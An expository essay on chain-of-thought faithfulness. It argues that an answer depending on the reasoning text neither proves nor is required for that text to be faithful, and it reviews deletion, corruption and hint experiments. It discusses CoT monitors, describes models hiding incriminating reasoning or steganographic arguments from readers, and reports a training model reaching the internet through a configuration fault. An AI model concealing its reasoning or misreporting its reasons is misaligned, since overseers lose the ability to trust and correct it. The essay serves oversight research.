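# Why dependence on reasoning text is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning

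## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning text a chain of thought, or CoT. Models tend to answer hard questions better when they write it. Because it is mostly in ordinary language, people who oversee these models would also like to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning text is *faithful* when it accurately describes how the model reached its answer and includes the factors that mattered most.

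One popular check on a model's reasoning text is to delete or alter it and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer *depends* on the text. Dependence doesn't establish whether the text is faithful, though it is easily mistaken for a test of faithfulness. An answer can depend on text that misleads its reader, and text that has no effect on the answer can still be an accurate report of the model's reasoning. Knowing how a model produces the text helps explain why.

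### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*, and it produces one token.

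A model generates reasoning text the same way it generates everything else it writes. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, compares the text to a scratch pad whose contents go back through all the model's layers to create the next steps, until the model reaches its final answer. The forward passes that produce the answer take both the question and the reasoning text as input. The answer *can* therefore depend on the text, but this process doesn't guarantee that it does.

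### Why writing extends the computation

An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass goes through the same number whether the question is trivial or very hard.

Later positions can use more than the written words. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, and attention draws on them. But each layer can use only what earlier positions computed in the layers below it. Layer 10 at a new position, for example, can use their results through layer 9 but nothing from higher layers. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It can return to the lower layers only through a written token, which comes out at the top and goes in again at the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*,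 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for reading reasoning text on this fact.

For example, suppose a four-layer network has to solve a twelve-step puzzle with no shortcuts, where each step needs the result of the one before. If each layer can do one step, a single forward pass completes only four. Extra positions do not help by themselves, because every position has the same four layers. But if the model writes down the result of step four, the next pass can start from that result and use all four layers again. Two intermediate tokens are enough, and the third pass produces the answer. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

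Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this picture into a measurement. They break a network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and look for the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something a person can read. The length of that chain is the *opaque serial depth*. For an ordinary transformer it grows as

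L × (log T + log D),

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the lists of numbers. The logarithms are there because a machine can add many numbers in parallel: it sums them in pairs, then sums the pairs, so that a thousand numbers take about ten rounds. A longer text thus adds very little depth to any one pass. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the three researchers calculate an upper bound of 11,662 operations at maximum text length. That figure counts bits of arithmetic and shouldn't be mistaken for a number of thoughts. What matters is the comparison with written reasoning, since a thousand tokens of text allow a chain roughly a thousand times as long.

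Results in complexity theory suggest that the limit affects some real problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) covers two tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve at every input length if standard conjectures hold: tracking a changing state and determining whether two points in a network are connected. However, both tasks become solvable if depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so a few more layers can handle much longer inputs. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the connection problem to separate long sequential reasoning from many short attempts in parallel. Planning may require more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite an old result that, under widely believed conjectures, planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice, has no such shallow solution.

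All of this concerns ordinary transformers, but some models are built differently. A *latent reasoning* model feeds the hidden state from its top layer back into the bottom layer without turning it into a word, and the opaque depth grows with every such step. A *looped* transformer is a milder case, which sends the same token through some of its layers more than once. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that applies 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Kahn, following a report in The Information, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping in part of its architecture. Raschka thinks this is likely but says OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. On the available description, long reasoning in Astra must still pass through text, though the model can do more computation between tokens. Raschka argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token just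 as extra layers would, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that among open models the depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. But models can get better at reasoning without text for other reasons. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that they improve when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. A newer model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning on a problem that its predecessor could solve only by doing so.

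### Why anyone asks whether the answer depends on the text

Korbak and colleagues define a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning text, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Developers already run such systems. *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (Business Today, 2026) describes one in which probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through a full transcript. In September 2026, a model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration fault. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because the system combines several kinds of monitoring, it is hard to tell from this episode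 how much the reasoning text contributed.

A monitor of this kind is useful only if the text contains what the monitor is meant to detect. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might. A model may *need* to write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise, or it may only *tend* to. Need is more reassuring, since a change in training can remove a tendency. If the worst harms require long planning, and long planning requires written tokens, then a model cannot cause those harms without written reasoning. So it seems natural to test whether the answer depends on the text, because dependence looks like a sign that the reasoning happens where a monitor can read it.

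But the bottleneck shows only that, on a sufficiently serial task, *some* information the model uses is in the tokens. It doesn't show that a person can understand that information. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits that models pick up from training on human writing. They also grant that a model could write only its benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states.

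Another line of research came to the same test by asking when people could trust a model's stated reasons. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning text short, inserted mistakes into it, and counted how often the answer changed. They reasoned that if the conclusion was already certain before the model wrote its reasons, there are no strong grounds for believing those reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later attempt to replicate the work, rightly describes their measure as a proxy for faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues themselves warned that text can influence the answer and still be unfaithful, or come after the conclusion and still be faithful.

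Many researchers skip the question. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text in a model or dataset, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as medicine (16 of 42 papers), though these counts are small.

### The claim and its two diagrams

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, put the point in the form that gives this subject its name. He was arguing against a mood: the view that only a fool would trust a model's stated reasoning. Much of the research behind that mood, he thought, had tested whether behaviour fits a simple causal diagram:

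question → reasoning text → answer

Here the question affects the answer only through the reasoning text. He called that property neither necessary nor sufficient for what people care about, which is whether the text reflects the actual thought process.

It isn't necessary, because the causes might run like this:

reasoning text ← inner reasoning → answer

On an easy question, a model may need only a single forward pass to determine the answer. The reasoning text and the answer then both reflect the same internal computation. Deleting the text would not change the answer, but the text may still have described that computation accurately.

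Dependence isn't sufficient either, because the answer can depend on the text in a way the reader doesn't expect. His example is steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. A model could write what looks like an argument from B to A while the same words carry a concealed argument from C to A. The answer would then depend entirely on the text, but a reader would still misunderstand how the model reached it.

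His property is stricter than dependence as defined above, which only requires that the answer would change or become less accurate without the text or with a different one. His argument still applies to dependence. If complete reliance on the text does not guarantee faithfulness, partial reliance cannot either, and in his second diagram the answer does not depend on the text in either sense.

He also doubted that passing the test is always desirable. Imagine that someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, and a machine then takes over your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine lets go just before the last word. If you say "French", you contradict the words that came out of your mouth, and by the experimenter's standard your reasoning was unfaithful. But you were right to ignore it, and it was never your reasoning. Experiments that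 insert errors into a model's text put the model in much the same position. (nostalgebraist later withdrew his account of a different experiment in the same post, one that used biased prompts, while maintaining that his broader conclusions survived.)

The same is true of people. Their notes can be honest or dishonest, whether or not they needed to write them.

| | The answer needs the writing | The answer does not need the writing |
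|---|---|---|
| **The writing is faithful** | A shopkeeper multiplies 4,738 by 692 on paper. She could not do it in her head, and the working shows how she got the product. | An accountant sees at once that 15% of 200 is 30. He then writes out for a client the steps he took in his head: 10% is 20, half of that is 10. |
| **The writing is not faithful** | A manager with thirty applicants hires whoever has the highest total on her score sheet. She has quietly raised the marks of people from her old school, and the sheet gives only "experience" as the reason. | A man has set his heart on a car because it is red. He then writes a list of reasons about fuel economy. |

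People who use dependence as a test of faithfulness have the shopkeeper and the car buyer in mind, but the test fails for the manager and the accountant.

### What would refute it

"Neither necessary nor sufficient" packs two claims together, and either could be true without the other.

Dependence is not sufficient if a model, like the manager, can give an answer that depends on its reasoning text even though the text is false or omits what mattered most. One clear case would establish this, while refuting it would require showing that it can never happen. A refutation based on the token bottleneck would have to rule out both that the tokens might carry information in a form readers miss and that something decisive might never reach the tokens.

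A counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that dependence makes faithfulness more likely. Lanham and colleagues say something close to this when they observe that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it is not post-hoc. The weaker claim could well be true, but settling it would require measuring how often reasoning text is faithful or unfaithful in the models and tasks that matter.

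The claim that dependence is not necessary means that a model can, like the accountant, write faithful text that its answer does not need. A critic could reject this by defining text as faithful only if it helped to produce the answer, but that would be a dispute about a word. An empirical refutation would be more interesting. It would have to show that whenever a model settles an answer internally, the text it then writes describes some other method, as when a person remembers a product and then writes out a multiplication that he never performed. Showing that this happens sometimes would not be enough.

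The two claims also need different evidence. As nostalgebraist complained, nobody fully knows how a language model reaches its conclusions, so nobody can directly compare the text with the process that produced the answer. In the manager's case, an experimenter can get around this by planting a cause, confirming that it changes the answer, and checking whether the text mentions it. The accountant's case is harder because someone has to find the reasoning inside the network and show that it matches what the model wrote.

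## What it means for an answer to depend on the reasoning text

"Dependence" covers at least four measurements, which can give different results for the same model. Each compares the answers a model gives with different text, or none, between the question and the answer. Here *t* is the model's own reasoning text, ∅ is no text, *f* is irrelevant text as long as *t*, and *t′* is a version of *t* that an experimenter has cut or corrupted. A(*t*) is the model's answer after its own text, A(∅) is its answer without any text, and *y* is the correct answer. P is the share of questions on which the statement in brackets is true.

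| Measurement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | P[A(*t*) = *y*] − P[A(∅) = *y*] | 75% − 75% = 0 |
| Answer change | P[A(*t′*) ≠ A(*t*)] | 40%, with *t′* = ∅ |
| Presence dependence | P[A(*f*) = A(*t*)] − P[A(∅) = A(*t*)] | 70% − 60% = 10% |
| Content dependence | P[A(*f*) ≠ A(*t*)] | 30% |

The last column describes an invented model that answers 100 yes/no questions. Deleting its reasoning text changes 40 answers and leaves 60 the same. Accuracy doesn't reveal the change, because 20 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong answers become right, so the model gets 75 right either way. If the text is instead replaced with the same amount of text about an unrelated puzzle, the model gives its original answer on 70 questions. Having any text at all therefore recovers 10 of the 40 lost answers on balance, and the other 30 depend on something in the original text. When *t′* is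 no text at all, presence and content dependence always add up to the answer change.

Answer change depends on what the experimenter does to the text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define it for a single step. They take a question that the model gets right, replace one step with a corrupted version, and have a model rewrite the rest of the reasoning. The step's necessity is the probability that the new answer is wrong.

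Probabilities can also replace counted answers. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare *p*, the probability of the model's answer after its own text, with *p₀*, the probability of the same answer when the model must reply without reasoning:

(log *p* − log *p₀*) / −(log *p* + log *p₀*)

They call this score *necessity*. Their *substantivity* score uses the same formula, but *p₀* is the probability after equally long reasoning about another task. To check the scores, they trained versions of a small open model to have known faults. They could identify a version that had the answer in its prompt by its necessity score, and one that wrote about an unrelated task before answering the question by its substantivity score.

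A high score under this formula doesn't mean that the answer would often change. A drop from 99% to 97% scores 0.50, while a drop from 50% to 25% scores only 0.33. Liu and colleagues also warn that some models have rarely seen missing or irrelevant reasoning in training, so the unfamiliar input itself may hurt their performance. They expect reasoning in a private code to score like ordinary reasoning on both measures, since the model needs the content in either case.

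### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

The tests that made dependence popular measured whether a model's answer changed when its reasoning text was altered. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. The samples averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, had the model answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full text.

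In the added-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to include an error, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The assistant had correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. After the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%.

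Both tests showed large differences between tasks. For each task, Lanham and colleagues averaged the share of answers that changed across all the places where they cut the text. The average was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 for ARC (Easy), the easier of two sets of school science questions. When they added mistakes instead, the figures were 0.52 and 0.07, and the order of the eight tasks was almost the same.

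Reasoning text can evidently change many answers without improving accuracy. The tasks ranked differently by accuracy gain than by answer change. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the text raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the task ranked second in answer change. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the text lowered accuracy by almost five points. Truncating it still changed answers as often as on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions on which the text improved accuracy.

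Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each gave the same answer with and without its reasoning text. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, answers depended less on the text as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that a model seems to produce faithful reasoning on a task only if it is capable enough at the task but not too capable.

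Much of the text that today's reasoning models write comes after they first reach their final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five such models for a trial answer after each step. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. Those later tokens may still have affected the answer, since the first match could have been luck, and a model may change its answer before returning to it. The amount of text needed to reach the answer also varies greatly between problems. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a second model could recover the answer to an easy logarithm problem from the first of 86 steps, but it needed all 45 steps for a problem about converting number bases.

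### Models that already know the answer

Some of the effect of model size follows from arithmetic. If a model is right both with and without its text, the two answers are the same. Deleting the text can therefore change the answer only on questions that the model gets wrong at least once, which means that

answer change ≤ error rate with text + error rate without text.

In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the large model scored 96% on ARC (Easy) both with and without its reasoning text. Its two answers to a question could differ only if at least one was wrong, so deleting the text could change at most about 8% of its answers, however it used that text. Any model that answers nearly every question correctly both ways will therefore look almost independent of its reasoning. On AQuA, the large model scored 43% with the text and 28% without, and these error rates are high enough that deleting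 the text could have changed every answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Oliver Bentham, Nathan Stringham and Ana Marasović tested this worry on three families of open models. They used the measure from the size comparison, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning text. Lanham and colleagues had interpreted a high share as unfaithfulness. Weak models could also score high because they favoured a particular letter, such as "A", whatever the question was. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the answer options, counting how often a model still picked the same letter, and dividing the original score by that rate.

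After the correction, small models looked less unfaithful, and the score tracked accuracy closely, with R² (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) rising from 0.025 to 0.74. The researchers suspect that capable models store the information from the reasoning steps in their weights and can use it without writing it down. They caution against using the rate of answer change to assess faithfulness at all.

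Part of that strong correlation may come from the correction itself. When the options are reordered, a model that can answer correctly still chooses the right answer, which usually has a new letter. With four options, it therefore repeats its old letter only about a quarter of the time. The correction divides by this small fraction, which increases the model's score. The simple bound above raises the same concern without the correction.

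This doesn't undermine the test as a measure of dependence. But if independence showed that a text was unfaithful, a model would become less honest about a subject simply by learning it well enough to answer without the text.

Human judgments give a further reason for doubt. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a benchmark in which people had marked reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful. Of the unfaithful texts, 69% led to a wrong answer, whereas the same-answer test tends to give its worst scores to models that answer correctly. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, where guessing scores 0.5, and did at least as well as any faithfulness metric tested. Among wrong answers alone, none of those metrics did detectably better than chance. The annotators could also be mistaken, but a faithfulness metric should detect unfaithful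 text better than checking whether the answer is correct.

### Corrupting a step and letting the model continue

If dependence varies with what a model already knows, it should rise with the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* with a larger version of the added-mistake experiment. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, and took questions from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They kept 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three written steps.

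For each question they corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the text, threw away everything after it, and made the model continue from there. Suppose the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The corrupted one has her buy 7, for a total of 12. The model can then do one of three things:

- carry on with 8 as if nothing had happened (*bypass*);
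- object that the problem gives 3 and not 7, and recover (*self-correction*);
- accept 12 and reach a wrong answer (*error propagation*).

The model continues directly from the damaged step, so it doesn't get a new turn to solve the problem again from the question.

Only error propagation counts as answer change, though a model that corrects the error has clearly read the text too. Correction and bypass are also hard to tell apart. A language model classified the continuations, and small changes to its instructions moved the share of bypass among the non-propagating cases from 4% to 89%. Jia and Mu therefore base their conclusions on error propagation, which stayed the same under every version.

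Across 21,238 continuations, Gemma propagated the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives these rates and those of two other models, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
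| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma's row has an obvious weakness. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and arithmetic signs, while on the other two sets they inserted misleading sentences, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Perhaps wrong numbers are just easier to shrug off. So Jia and Mu ran both kinds of corruption on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard:

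| Kind of corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or signs | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentences | 6.5% | 18.6% |

When numbers were changed, error propagation rose about sixteenfold from the easy task to the hard one. Making the changed number only slightly wrong had little effect on either task. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, and task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of what the model explained, while the type of corruption accounted for 0.8%.

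The 98.8% is a share of the *explained* variation only, and the type of corruption can still matter. On the hard arithmetic, it makes a difference of 46 points, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Jia and Mu's explanation is that a wrong number does damage only where the model is calculating with it. On two other tasks, evaluating true/false expressions and counting objects, changed numbers did slightly less damage than misleading sentences. A low rate of error propagation may therefore mean either that the model ignored its text or that the experimenter corrupted a part that didn't matter.

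Checks by two human annotators suggest that the automatic labels overstate the rate for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sources, the annotators found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The three sources kept the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The best evidence that difficulty affects the rate comes from within MMLU, where the format and the corruptions are the same throughout. The rate there ranges from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category, although the second figure is based on only 54 continuations.

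Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma but at higher rates, as expected given that the same questions are harder for it. When numbers were changed, its error propagation was about 12% on GSM8K and about 78% on the multistep arithmetic.

The DeepSeek model, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, propagated few errors even on sets where it usually fails. It propagated errors less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, which Jia and Mu attribute partly to their filter for long answers. They think reasoning training has taught the model to check its work. There may be a simpler explanation. The model writes a long thinking section before its numbered solution, and the researchers corrupted steps in the solution. If the thinking section was still in the input, the model could have taken the right answer from there.

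Jia and Mu are clear that their test measures whether the text constrains the answer and not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

### When the text makes the same point twice

A model's answer can also depend on its reasoning text without depending on any particular sentence in it. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and measuring how often the answer changed. One of them, the large open model Kimi-K2.5, was 94 percentage points more accurate on GSM8K with reasoning text than without it, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Kimi's dependence on its text is therefore almost complete when measured by accuracy gain but close to zero when measured by single-sentence deletion.

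Redundancy would explain this. For example, a model might work out 17 × 6 in two ways. It first writes that 17 × 5 is 85 and adds 17 to get 102. Then it writes that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, which also add up to 102. Deleting any one sentence still leaves a complete calculation. But if both calculations are deleted, a model that can't multiply without writing out the steps can't get the answer.

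Basu and Chakraborty put a bound on this. If the text contains *k* separate pathways, each sufficient for the answer, then removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. They infer that the share of deletions that change the answer is also at most 1/*k*, so that

*k* ≤ 1 / (share of deletions that change the answer).

About 91% of deletions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on GSM8K, so the bound allows only one pathway. The bound assumes that the pathways share no steps, because deleting a step common to all of them could break every pathway at once.

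They then use the bound to reject redundancy as an explanation for low scores, but it doesn't support that conclusion. GPT-5.4 changed its answer after only 0.1% of deletions when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They argue that redundancy would require at least 1,000 separate pathways, which they consider absurd for such a simple task. The bound gives the *largest* number of pathways compatible with the score, however, so a score of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 pathways but doesn't require that many. Two are enough, as the multiplication shows, because breaking one of two sufficient pathways disrupts half of them and changes no answers. GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews may well be ornamental, since the task is easy and the model can probably get the answer from the review alone, but the bound can't establish that.

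Some of the repetition is unnecessary. When Yu and colleagues removed the steps that their necessity test marked as unnecessary, one model's average GSM8K solution shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0 without losing accuracy. They removed steps one after another and tested each against the steps that remained, so if two calculations were equivalent, the second would become necessary once the first was gone. A test that deletes each sentence from the full text and restores it before deleting the next would mark both calculations as unnecessary.

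A better test also corrupts the other steps that could serve as a backup for the one being tested. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) introduces a score that, as Basu and Chakraborty describe it, averages a step's effect when the rest of the reasoning is intact and when it is corrupted. Even by this score, only a small subset of steps on common benchmarks had much influence on the answer. The paper acknowledges that its method may miss some causal pathways. Removing every combination of sentences would find more of them, but a text of only 20 sentences has over a million combinations.

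## What it means for reasoning text to be faithful

Deleting or corrupting reasoning text shows whether the answer depends on it. Researchers use "faithful" for at least four properties, and whether such a test also detects unfaithful text depends on which one they mean. An easy question is enough to show how these properties differ.

Suppose someone asks a model whether 48,215 is divisible by 5. The model writes "It ends in 5, so it is divisible by 5" and answers yes. Suppose also that the network settled the question by checking the last digit within a single forward pass, and that it would give the same answer whatever the text contained. The model has stated its real reason, even though its answer didn't depend on the text.

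| Text is faithful if it... | How to check | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| determines the answer by itself | Keep the text, but change the number in the question to 48,217 | Unfaithful: the model now answers no |
| truly describes how the model reached the answer | Compare the text with the computation inside the network | Faithful |
| names every factor that mattered | Find out what changes the answer, and look for it in the text | Faithful: only the last digit matters |
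| lets a reader predict what the model will do | Use the text to predict the answers to altered questions | Faithful: a new last digit can change the answer, a new first digit can't |

Many experiments define faithful reasoning text as text the model depends on, or test only whether changing the text changes the answer. Either approach can label a true text unfaithful. nostalgebraist complained about this in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, but the practice has continued. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into a small open model's reasoning about safe and unsafe playlist requests. They treated the text as faithful on the hard cases, where the errors badly hurt the model's performance, and as decorative on the easy cases, where they didn't. The errors had a lasting effect on the model's representation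 of safety in the hard cases and only a brief one in the easy cases. This fits their view that the model used its text on the hard cases, although they had selected those cases because errors changed the outcome. It doesn't show that the text on the easy cases was false.

The true-description definition is older. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) take it from a survey by Jacovi and Goldberg, who define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Siegel and colleagues call this *explanatory* faithfulness. Their *causal* faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the text.

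Checking whether a text truly describes the model's reasoning requires looking inside the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They check whether the text engages the same internal concepts that support the model's direct answer, then remove the shared concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. In the example, removing the network's representation of the last digit should lower the probability of "yes". A text can therefore do well on this test even if the model doesn't need the text to reach its answer. The drop varied a lot between layers and was largest in the middle to late ones. They also found that overlap alone doesn't show that the shared concepts drive the answer. Even a large drop would leave some doubt about whether the text is faithful, because a text can involve the right concept and get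 its role wrong ("It ends in 5, which is odd, so it is divisible by 5").

Prediction is easier to check. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes changing the factor that the text presents as decisive and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the text implies. But a false account can pass this test if it predicts the same answers as the true one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other features calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Carrying gives the right sum for any two numbers, so a reader who believed this account would predict every correct answer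 and still be wrong about the method.

### Naming the factors that mattered

Experimenters like the third definition in the table because they can plant a factor and then look for it in the text. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. A useful explanation has to mention the influential factors and leave out the rest. In the divisibility example, repeating the question would include all five digits, so a reader couldn't tell which one mattered.

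They built a measure around this. It inserts a random word into a question and records how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move:

shift = ½ × the sum of |new probability − old probability| over all answers

In one question, the model must decide whether a sentence about people in a carriage pulled by four horses implies, contradicts or leaves open that the horses are scrawny. Describing the horses as "joyous" produced a shift of 0.7, and the model's explanation mentioned the word. The final score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, calculated over many such insertions. A score of zero means that mentions carry no information about influence.

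The two measures can rank the same explanations differently. An older test counts how often an explanation omits an inserted word that changed the answer. Explanations from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, omitted such words 24.1% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 29.3% of the time on the set that includes the horses, so the common-sense explanations looked slightly more faithful. The correlation measure reversed that order, at 0.083 for the common-sense set and 0.411 for the other. The common-sense explanations mentioned influential words because they repeated much of the question, whether or not it affected the answer.

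Siegel and colleagues also varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering. On the set with the horses, explanations given after the answer scored higher at all three model sizes. On another common-sense set, where the model had to identify which of two sentences was absurd, they scored lower at all three. An explanation given after the answer can't have influenced it, so these scores don't measure the answer's dependence on the explanation. The measure is also crude, because it checks only for the inserted word and would accept an illogical explanation that used it.

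In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to testing faithfulness by planting a hint in the question and judging the reasoning text unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. They think this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, which is unavoidable when a model compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. With a larger reasoning budget, the models mentioned the hint more often, in up to 90% of texts in some settings.

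No text can include everything, so faithful text can leave out the routine parts of a computation, such as recognising the digits or understanding the word "divisible", which nobody would want to read about. But it must include what decided the outcome. If a hint changed the answer, it was one of the factors that mattered most, and a reader who doesn't know about it will misjudge why the model answered as it did. Passing a different test doesn't make up for that omission, particularly when the test only measures whether corrupting the text changes the answer.

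### The objection from definition

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful text:

- *Causal relevance.* Each step has to matter. If someone can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion has to depend on the reasoning, which rules out ulterior motives and post-hoc rationalization.
- *Completeness.* The text has to disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion.
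- *Soundness.* The reasoning has to meet the relevant standards, such as logical correctness.

They call these requirements jointly necessary. If they are right, the divisibility text is unfaithful, because the model still answers yes when "It ends in 5" is changed to "It does not end in 5", which makes the step irrelevant. Dependence would then be necessary for faithfulness by definition, and the claim that it is neither necessary nor sufficient would be wrong about necessity.

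Reasoning text can be faithful even when the answer doesn't depend on it. A ship's log is accurate when the voyage causes the entries, even though the ship would have sailed the same course without it. Likewise, the same internal check can cause both a model's text and its answer. Defining faithfulness as dependence still has a serious rationale, since text that helps produce the answer has to contain something useful, while text that doesn't could contain almost anything. The tests by Lanham and colleagues rest on the same idea. A lack of dependence is therefore a reason to suspect that the text is unfaithful, but the suspicion can be mistaken.

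The objection is also hard to reconcile with the basic definition Barez and colleagues give elsewhere, that a faithful explanation describes a correct *causal abstraction* of the model's computation. A causal abstraction is a simplified causal model in which changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. "The last digit decides the answer" is such a model. If researchers changed the network's internal representation of the digit from 5 to 7 and the answer changed to no, the text would have described the computation correctly, whether or not the network used the text to produce its answer.

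Their second requirement, that the conclusion depends on the reasoning, is ambiguous. It could mean that the conclusion depends on the written words, or that it depends on the reasons those words report. Their example is a model that correctly adds the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13, to get 30. After someone adds a false hint to the question, the model writes 32 instead and doesn't mention the hint. The problem with this text is that the stated step isn't the real reason for the answer. In the divisibility example, the stated step is the real reason, so the text meets the requirement if "reasoning" means the reasons and fails only if it means the words. The negation test for causal relevance tests dependence on the words, so it is stricter than the definition it is supposed to spell out.

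Barez and colleagues have already relaxed one requirement for a similar reason. In the 2025 version of their paper, they required soundness, so a model that made an arithmetic mistake and honestly wrote it down counted as unfaithful. In the 2026 version, they grant that soundness isn't strictly required, because the model itself can reason incorrectly, though they still list it among the jointly necessary properties. If an honest report of bad reasoning can be faithful, it is hard to deny that an honest report of reasoning that took place inside the network can be too.

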